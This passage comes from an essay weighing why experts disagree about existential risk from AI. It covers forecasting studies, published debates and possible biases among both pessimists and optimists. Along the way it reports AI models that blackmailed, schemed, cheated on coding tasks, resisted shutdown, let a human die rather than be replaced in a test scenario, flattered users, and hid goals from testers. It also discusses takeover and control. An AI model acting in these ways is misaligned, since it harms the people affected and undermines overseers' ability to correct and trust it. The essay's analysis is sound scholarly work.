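| Gloom about governments and companies | Correction may come too late | Specialists in aircraft or drug safety |

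Some explanations aren't specific to one premise. Deference to a respected figure could raise all four numbers, so the critic would need new judges for each. The judges may also have biases of their own, or know too little about AI to be worth asking.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study close to this test in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The journal Risk Analysis published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

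In the 2022 tournament, the 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view before looking for the cruxes of their disagreement. All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction, as well as a collapse that kept the population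 below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. At the end, the most worried sceptic said 2 percent and the least worried member of the concerned group said 2.4, so the groups still did not overlap.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none of the group raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60 percent to 30. If fear or loyalty had fixed their estimates, we wouldn't expect news about regulation to change them. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Valentine, who traced the fear of AI to early trauma, could answer that these people felt better because somebody had finally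 listened to them.

### Four hypotheses about the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations. One was that the two sides had not listened to each other, as some readers of the 2022 tournament suspected. The project gave moderate evidence against this. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the arguments each group listed for the other side closely matched those the other side listed for itself. But people can list an argument without finding it persuasive. The sceptics also thought, much more than the concerned group did, that one of the best arguments for concern was the need for caution about very bad outcomes, even unlikely ones. This suggests that some sceptics thought the concerned group was describing an unlikely danger, when its members thought the danger was fairly likely.

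Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement and collected quick forecasts on 33 of the most promising, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They rated a question highly if they expected its answer to change people's estimates for 2100. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20 percent might think there is a 35 percent chance of evidence by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28 percent if that evidence appeared and lower it to about 16 percent if it didn't. That would have made it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

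One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement between the groups was of this kind. It asked whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should on average narrow the gap by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

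Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic who says 0.1 percent therefore can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will later say 1 percent or higher. Also, 70 years remain between 2030 and 2100, and there might be a better question that nobody thought of. People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system that defies a government, while someone who doesn't might picture a laboratory test that only technically meets the definition.

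The two groups would also change their estimates in response to different events. Both gave a 5 percent chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. If this happened, the median concerned participant would lower her estimate from 25 percent to 2 percent, but the median sceptic's would stay the same. The answers to some commonly discussed questions, such as whether AI will speed up American economic growth, would not change the median estimate in either group.

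A third hypothesis, that the groups had different long-term expectations, had substantial support. When asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. A critic who attributes the concerned group's estimates to a gloomy temperament has to explain why the sceptics, who supposedly lack it, give a 30 percent chance to outcomes nearly as bad.

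The fourth hypothesis was that the two groups had different general views of the world. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

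Temperament could have its largest effect here, because personality may influence how much a person trusts a long argument. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics were more punctual and spent longer on each question, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. These differences don't show who is right. The researchers suggest checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more or less accurate forecasts. If such people were less accurate on subjects unrelated to AI, a critic would have an independent reason to discount their estimates about AI.

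### Why peers' opinions were informative

For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 percent or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 percent to 6 percent.

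Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people might defer to their friends and intellectual allies, or might reason that if someone whose judgment they trust has changed her mind by 2030, she must have learned something surprising. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely but leave the question for later work.

The two readings have different implications for an error theory. A group can stay wrong for a long time if its members follow their peers whatever the peers' reasons are, but treating a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence is a sensible shortcut. An experimenter could separate the two by asking participants to imagine that their peers changed their minds and fully explained why, giving no reasons the participants hadn't already considered. Participants who would still follow their peers are probably deferring to them.

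Both groups could be using the shortcut and still be too selective about whom they trust. The sceptics' median would not change if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, whereas the concerned group would respond somewhat to a change in the superforecasters' estimates. The superforecasters' record only partly justifies the sceptics in ignoring the specialists, because it covers short-range forecasts.

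### Reasons people give in public

The collaboration involved only 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a larger group through existing interviews from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

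Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and premises, and a third checked both versions against the source and combined them. The models classified each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgment. They also added premises that the speaker seemed to assume but never stated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 sampled arguments.

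The researchers then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the conclusions as conflicting in 7,526 of them and identified the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were settled. On average, about 40 percent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts, and 11 percent values.

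Two of the guests were Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks people overstate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves, and thinks a fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

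The most common pessimistic mechanism, described by 12 of the guests, was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. Ten speakers on the optimistic side saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Others said that people design AI, so it would lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. These disagreements are about the premises of the argument for concern, so people who debate those premises seem to at least be addressing the reasons both sides give.

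But the reasons people give may not be the ones that produce their beliefs. Koçak and colleagues say they analysed what speakers expressed, which may differ from their private reasoning. A man who fears AI because his friends do won't say so on a podcast. He will say that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and the models will record a causal claim. Someone who dismisses the danger because he owns shares in AI companies will sound just as reasonable. The study therefore can't refute an error theory in either case.

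We can test whether a belief depends on the reason someone gives for it by checking whether the belief changes when the reason no longer holds. Suppose an optimist says he isn't worried because superintelligence is at least 50 years away. Three years later he thinks it is ten years away but is no more worried. Unless he has found a new argument, the date was probably never his reason. The same applies to a pessimist who says he is worried because nobody is working on safety, but whose estimate of the risk doesn't change when thousands of people start.

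### AI far more capable than people, with goals nobody intended

The first premise passes the test fairly well. The sceptics in the 2023 project, most of them superforecasters rather than AI developers, gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave 88 percent. This counts against the suspicion that AI companies have talked everyone into believing in very capable machines. Both superforecasters and AI experts have since proved too cautious about progress.

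The best objection is that AI could surpass people at most mental work without being far more capable than them at everything that matters. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need humans, and thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage. An estimate of harm by 2100 depends heavily on how long AI takes to gain these remaining abilities.

The best-known evidence from 2025 for the second premise is a list of cases that Yudkowsky and Soares published online to accompany their book. Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, resorted to blackmail and scheming, and an earlier Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively after an update.

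In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the behaviour on the list is rare and that people also cheat, flatter and hate, so it is no evidence of the alien motives that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The three have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company that some people accuse of endangering the world.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who want ice cream and use contraception. They argue that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while training adjusts all of a system's parameters directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

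A reader of Barnett and colleagues answered that this access gives developers much cruder control than the argument suggests, because they pick only a fairly simple score and let an automatic rule set each value. Another pointed out that goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a threat. A third recalled a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away.

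The evidence supports a weak version of the premise, that training sometimes produces behaviour developers didn't want. This happened long before anyone had a commercial reason to say so. A stronger version, that training will give a very capable system goals incompatible with human survival, is uncertain. Millions of people use AI systems every day and mostly get the help they asked for, but we don't know whether the exceptions will become rarer or more serious as systems improve.

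### Power, and the time left to correct mistakes

The third premise is that many different goals reward gaining power. The 2025 evidence for it includes a hypothetical scenario, set up by Anthropic, in which models from several companies let a human die rather than be replaced.

One objection is that Anthropic built the scenario to see whether this could happen, so it doesn't show how often it would. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined cases in which models seemed to resist being shut down, and attributed them to confusion about the instructions. When they told the models clearly to allow the shutdown, the resistance stopped. Most people have goals that money and influence would serve, yet very few try to conquer the world. The premise is strongest for a system that pursues one goal without limit, and nobody has shown that training produces such a system.

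The 2023 project asked participants to imagine putting this premise to a panel of 100 evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers. Participants estimated the probability that at least 40 percent of the panel would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue self-preservation and resources, potentially without limit. The median estimate was about 50 percent among concerned participants and 30 percent among sceptics. But in both groups, learning the panel's answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

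Participants' comments on a related question suggest why. The question was whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI systems pursuing such instrumental goals. A concerned participant said he wouldn't change his estimate much because such demonstrations were easy to produce. A sceptic also expected more of them, but thought people would respond by not trusting AI to act on its own. He could accept the third premise and still reject the argument, because he expected people to correct the problem.

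Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can defeat humanity, when mistakes are survivable, and a time after, when they aren't. Safety methods have to be developed in the first period and work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between the two. They give Microsoft as an example of something powerful enough to resist control in some ways but unable to take over the world. They argue that AI will pass through similar intermediate stages, during which developers can find and fix problems. OpenAI's models became much easier to control in this way from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

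This is good evidence about faults that developers can see, but weaker evidence about a fault that a system has reason to hide, since repairing the visible faults might not fix the hidden one. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems support both sides, because developers contained the agents, but only after the break-ins.

In the 2023 project, the concerned specialists' estimates responded to events most clearly on the question of how governments and companies would behave, as the three who welcomed the reaction to GPT-4 showed. This counts against the possible criticism that these specialists are simply cynical about governments and companies.

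Even if all four premises hold, some people might survive. The sceptics put a lot of weight on the difficulty of killing everyone, including people in remote places. But this explains only part of the gap, because the median sceptic put the probability of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years at 1 percent, while the median concerned participant put it at 32 percent.

### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

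The most serious charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is that no observation could count against the pessimists' theory until it was too late. If an AI system behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicted it. If it behaves well, they say developers trained it to seem friendly, so its behaviour reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. It's possible, but we don't take it seriously without specific evidence. They think the method is closer to theology than to science, and add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would get them to act friendly.

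Part of this charge follows from the rules of probability. If finding bad behaviour makes a theory more likely, not finding it must make the theory less likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous. She also thinks testers have a 50 percent chance of catching serious misbehaviour if it is dangerous and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If they catch some, she should raise her estimate to about 38 percent. If they don't, she should lower it to about 14 percent. The two changes needn't be the same size, but she can't raise her estimate in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

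The best reply is that a prediction can test a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. Pessimists who expected general, agent-like AI within decades made a prediction that could have failed, at a time when many people thought such AI impossible, and events have supported them. But an optimist may expect the same systems up to the point where the pessimists expect a takeover. Nothing before then can decide between the two views, and the optimist's is just as hard to test. The fourth premise also implies that a system with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, so both sides should expect roughly the same friendly behaviour early on.

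The reply is sound, but it doesn't protect every version of the argument. A theory that allows any observation is unfalsifiable, whatever its rivals predict. A system too weak to take over is probably also too weak to hide its intentions perfectly. If AI improves gradually, there should be a period when testers catch systems with dangerous goals making clumsy plans. A pessimist who accepts gradual progress should therefore expect such cases, and should become less worried if years of careful testing don't find any. A pessimist who expects a sudden jump in ability can avoid this prediction, but needs good evidence for the jump.

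The charge matters more for estimates near certainty, because they need strong support. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. But someone who puts the chance at 10 percent can accept most of what Barnett and colleagues write about the evidence and keep her estimate, because she never claimed that the argument was proved.

### What should change an estimate

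Both sides can avoid the charge by saying beforehand what would change their minds, as the participants in the 2023 project did. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if a given event happened by 2030. The more pessimistic group started with a median of 25 percent and the other with 0.10 percent.

| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
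|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 0.09% |
| Company investment in AI at or below a quarter of its 2021 level | 10% | 0.05% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% |
| A declared war between major powers lasting a year | 40% | 0.20% |

Surprisingly, the concerned group's median would stay at 25 percent if testers found the dangerous abilities, presumably because its members already expected AI to develop them. If AI killed people in two separate, increasingly deadly events, the group's median would be 37 percent according to a ten-minute forecast, but 17 percent according to an hour-long forecast on a similar question. Such events would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting, so it isn't obvious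 whether they should raise or lower an estimate.

For a reader with no fixed view, these observations should lower an estimate:

- Serious misbehaviour becomes rarer as systems become more capable, including in situations that developers didn't train them for.
- A method for controlling AI keeps working on systems stronger than those its inventors tested.
- Independent testers with full access look hard for hidden goals for several years and find none.

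And these should raise it:

- Systems behave well when they can tell that someone is testing them, and worse when they can't.
- Developers train away a harmful goal, and it later turns out that the system only learned to hide it.
- Companies find a serious fault and release the system anyway because a competitor is about to overtake them.

Each of them bears on the second or fourth premise. Informed people disagree most about these two premises, and evidence on them could emerge before a catastrophe. More news of impressive AI abilities would be less informative, since even the sceptics already expect very capable systems this century.

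### What it means if people still disagree

After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups in the 2023 project were still about 20 percentage points apart. We would expect the gap to persist if the concerned group were biased, but also if the sceptics were. The sceptics might be too attached to the idea that the world changes slowly, or reluctant to say anything that sounds like science fiction.

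However, a disagreement can last even if nobody is biased. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 percent and a concerned specialist at 25, and they see a result that both consider ten times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The sceptic should go up to 1 percent and the specialist to 77. They have interpreted the evidence identically, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To get from 0.12 percent to 20, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as probable if AI is dangerous, and few events short of a disaster would provide that.

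Different starting points can also be reasonable when people know very little. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that is known to have a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you could say one in six, counting only the known star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six, counting the possible stars too. CSET thinks uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind, arising more from ignorance than from chance. One person may count only demonstrated dangers while another counts every danger that nobody has ruled out, and a survey will record both answers as probabilities.

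Bias and differing priors should lead people to respond differently to new evidence. Before an important test of an AI system, researchers could ask both sides how likely each result would be if AI were dangerous and if it weren't. People who merely have different priors should be able to agree on many of these figures, and should adjust their estimates of the danger accordingly once the result is known. Biased people are more likely to revise the figures afterwards and conclude that the result supports what they already thought.

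Until somebody does this, a reader can't infer from the disagreement alone that either side is biased. She also can't easily settle on the middle, because it depends on how she averages the two estimates. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, gives about 1.7 percent.

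## Applying the same test to optimism

People who give low estimates of AI risk also have motives and habits of mind that could bias them. Many of them work for companies that sell AI or have spent decades building it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field lists LeCun's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe as effectively zero and Yampolskiy's as 99 percent. If psychology can explain Yampolskiy's estimate, it may be able to explain LeCun's too.

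A critic who applies a debunking argument to only one side will mislead his readers even if everything he says is true. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance of danger from AI. Testimony from worried specialists would triple her odds, and testimony from unworried ones would cut them to a third, so after hearing both she is still at 5 percent. If the critic then convinces her that the worried specialists' testimony is worthless because of bias, she drops to 1.7 percent. But if the unworried specialists are just as biased, she should disregard their testimony too and return to 5 percent.

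People can easily find a bias on either side. Alexander uses himself as an example in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He is a well-off straight white man, so a liberal could attribute his views to that group's conservative leanings. He thinks such arguments tend to be unproductive because everyone is biased all the time. But some biases may be stronger than others, so the evidence for each is worth checking.

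### Expecting normal life to continue

*Normalcy bias*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the bias as refusing to plan for or react to a disaster that has never happened. People who regularly deal with small hazards come to treat them as the worst that can happen, as flood plain managers did. A developer who has dealt with rude chatbots and agents that delete files may likewise expect the next failure to be similarly small.

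Each AI release that passes without disaster may strengthen this expectation, but should do so only slightly. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander gives a similar calculation about sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon, and on another the chance is zero. Someone who at first thinks the theories equally likely should still give the first a probability of 48.5 percent after three new weapons and no nuclear attack. With the same figures, ten AI releases without a catastrophe would lower that probability only to 45 percent.

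Some evidence suggests that informed people expect too little change. Forecasters underestimated AI progress, and 42 percent of the experts in Field's survey agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. But the forecasters also expected too much progress in green technology, which a general habit of expecting things to stay the same doesn't explain. It is also usually sensible to expect next year to resemble this one.

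Some optimism about AI may come from optimism about technology in general. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes in many countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI, although the link was weaker in some places. People with this belief may be assuming that AI will turn out like vaccines and electricity without checking whether the comparison holds, or they may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from technology's good record.

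### Disbelief in what people can't picture

When Joe Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously, but he still couldn't picture the disaster. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities, while AI made him think of "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith writes that his head was convinced but his gut still expected normality. At first he took this as a sign that the argument might be wrong.

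He began to trust his gut less after trying the latest language models. He had expected them to improve quickly, yet seeing them still worried him more. If people can foresee that a likely event will alarm them, they should factor in some of that alarm now. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. If she says 10 percent because the model doesn't exist yet and nothing feels wrong, her estimate is too low by her own standards.

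Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimate of 5 percent included a 65 percent chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by 2070, which implied a risk of only about 8 percent if they arrived. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

Fear can also make people overestimate a danger when they are close to it. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have more data by then, but he says this is a judgment call.

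A predictable increase in worry is not always a mistake. Carlsmith describes a passenger in a boat on a river with an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign further down saying so. She should expect to pass that place without seeing a sign and raise her estimate to 10 percent. Raising it to 50 percent would be a mistake, because she saw only what she expected. The same rule applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom must think there is at most a 1 percent chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99 percent or lower.

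Carlsmith's account is good evidence about his own thinking, but surveys don't clearly show the same pattern in other people. Machine-learning researchers' median estimate doubled between 2023 and December 2024, but superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity barely changed between 2022 and 2026, despite enormous progress in AI. Different people answered each time, so neither comparison is conclusive. A better test would be to ask people how high they would put the risk if a particular kind of model appeared, then ask the same people again when it did. If their second answers were usually higher, many of them probably have Carlsmith's problem.

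### Careers and money

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes how a career in AI can make its dangers hard to accept. Bengio, who began his research career in 1986, read Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI before publication. He understood the argument but continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years instead of decades to centuries. He thinks it hurts researchers to consider that their work may be destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments.

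Bengio's admission of his own bias is easier to believe than a claim that his opponents are biased would be. But he wrote it after changing his mind, and people who change their minds may be too ready to explain their old opinion as a weakness. He also says that new evidence about AI's abilities changed his view, so his motives did not stop him from responding to it. He thinks biases probably still affect him, and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

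Surveys are consistent with the idea that careers in AI make people more optimistic about it, but they don't establish this. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew study of more than 5,000 members of the American public and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. Those who had published were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, education and the economy. They might have been protecting their careers, but they might also know more, or have chosen the field because they were already hopeful. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more worried than the public about a deadly or very costly disaster, so working on AI evidently doesn't stop people from expecting harm.

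If money lowers concern, people in industry should be less worried than academics. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale), but slightly less that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (2.71 versus 2.93). Fewer than 20 people in industry answered, so neither difference means much. A more informative test would follow engineers who leave AI companies and sell their shares, to see whether their estimates of the risk rise, as with safety researchers who change jobs.

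Familiarity could have a similar effect. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* cites a review of 208 experiments on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it. Developers who use a system every day may therefore come to think it is safe. The experiments date from 1968 to 1987, so they didn't test opinions about modern AI. Many safety researchers also use these systems every day, so familiarity could affect them too.

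In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares mention money, status and the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how hard their own projects will be) to explain the behaviour of AI companies, but they also think the field has grown used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Amodei has calmly put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Amodei's estimate isn't low, though, so growing used to risk may explain why he keeps building AI, but not why other people think the danger is small.

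### Social penalties for sounding alarmed

Some people may privately worry about AI but say little because they don't want to look foolish. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2013 argument that climate scientists may systematically underreport their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. AI researchers could do the same, although their field has different customs.

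Yudkowsky and Soares recall in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that people who seriously warned about superintelligence in 2015 got puzzled looks and little sympathy. They also suspect that executives could then raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. Both could be true if funders liked a dramatic claim but avoided anyone who wanted to act on it. To test the explanation, a critic would have to identify which audiences punished alarm and which rewarded it.

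Social penalties mainly affect what people say in public, so they should matter less in anonymous surveys. In Field's survey, which collected no personal information, 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and most of them probably meant it.

### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, then how much they agreed with nine statements. They then read a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again.

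Of the roughly 26 people who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. This gap depends on the answers of a small group. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety research may cause some of the scepticism. Someone who has never considered that a system might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere has little reason to doubt that we can turn it off.

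But people may learn the term because they are already worried. Safety researchers need it for their work, and almost none of them agreed with the statement. Suppose that about ten of the 26 were safety researchers and that none of the ten agreed. The other 16 would include all four people who agreed, or 25 percent. This would reduce the gap from 26 percentage points to 16, and the gap would disappear if three more of the 16 had agreed.

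If ignorance keeps concern low, reading a good introduction should raise it. None of the passages, including one by Russell, had a clear effect. This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, divided among four passages, reached the last part of the survey. Giving a proper course on AI safety to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers would be a stronger test.

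People who are less concerned about the risks also don't necessarily dismiss them. Since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), from which Field took his categories of objection, quotes a similar concession from Russell, who says that some of the reasons people give for denying the problem resemble wishful thinking, but others are more substantial.

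### The charge of survivorship bias

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that a fear of our own technology is deeply coded into human culture. He cited the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. In a 2023 public debate, LeCun said that Socrates opposed writing, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and people once thought passengers couldn't breathe on a train going 50 kilometres per hour. The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

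Critics call this survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some test. The list includes writing, printing and trains because they turned out to be safe enough, and it omits passenger airships, some pesticides and cancer-causing food additives because the warnings about them were right. As with the argument about coffee, anyone who looks for false alarms will find some.

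The criticism is correct if the list is meant to show how often new technologies are dangerous. The best defence of the list is that it shows how easily people become alarmed. If people would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is no evidence of danger, and false alarms are the right kind of example. The example of airships doesn't refute this. But to show that people are easily alarmed, Andreessen and LeCun would also have to count the safe inventions that frightened nobody, such as the zip. Even then, they would have discredited only the fear, not the arguments for concern.

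According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun also argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. This defence doesn't depend on most technologies being safe. Dangerous technologies support it, because people stopped travelling in airships after seeing them burn. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

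This is a much better argument, but it assumes that people will survive their mistakes with AI and have time to correct them, which contradicts the fourth premise of the argument for concern. Bengio had said in the debate that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier, but they may have said it too soon. If Bengio is right about AI, past countermeasures are a poor guide to whether new ones will arrive in time.

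Pessimists can make the same mistake with their own examples. *Making Sense of the Death Race* lists scientists who harmed themselves with their work, including Max Valier, who died in 1930 when one of his experimental rocket engines exploded. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such cases are not all that rare. But they don't count the engineers who came to no harm, so their list can't show how rare such cases are.

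### Is the evidence equal?

Most explanations of pessimism have a counterpart that could explain optimism.

| Possible cause of too much concern | Possible cause of too little | How the evidence compares |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming headlines and vivid stories | Disbelief in what people can't picture | Better for headlines, which raised the public's concern in experiments |
| Attention, funding and careers in AI safety | Salaries, shares and careers in AI | Weak for both |
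| Worried people enter AI safety | Hopeful people enter AI development | Better for AI safety, where estimates are far higher than among other researchers |
| Pressure on safety specialists to hide low estimates | Pressure on other researchers to hide high ones | Mostly testimony for both |
| General gloom | General faith in science | Correlations for both, with no proof of cause |
| An appetite for stories about the end of the world | Expecting normal life to continue | Better for expecting normality, since forecasters underestimated AI progress |
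| Little knowledge of machine learning | Little knowledge of AI safety | Field found some sign of both, but can't show that either changes estimates |

The evidence is stronger in some rows than in others, but the differences don't all favour one side. Researchers have mostly linked even the better-supported causes to the public's concern, the speed of AI progress or who joins a field, not to errors in estimates of harm.

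Financial bias might also be stronger among optimists, because far more money depends on companies continuing to build AI than on people continuing to fear it. But nobody has measured how much this bias lowers optimists' risk estimates, or how much attention and funding raise pessimists' estimates. Without such figures, readers have no general reason to discount one side's word more than the other's. They may still have reason to discount a particular speaker, such as one who owns shares in an AI company or earns a living by warning about AI.

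## A worked assessment: the alarm of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The same day, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

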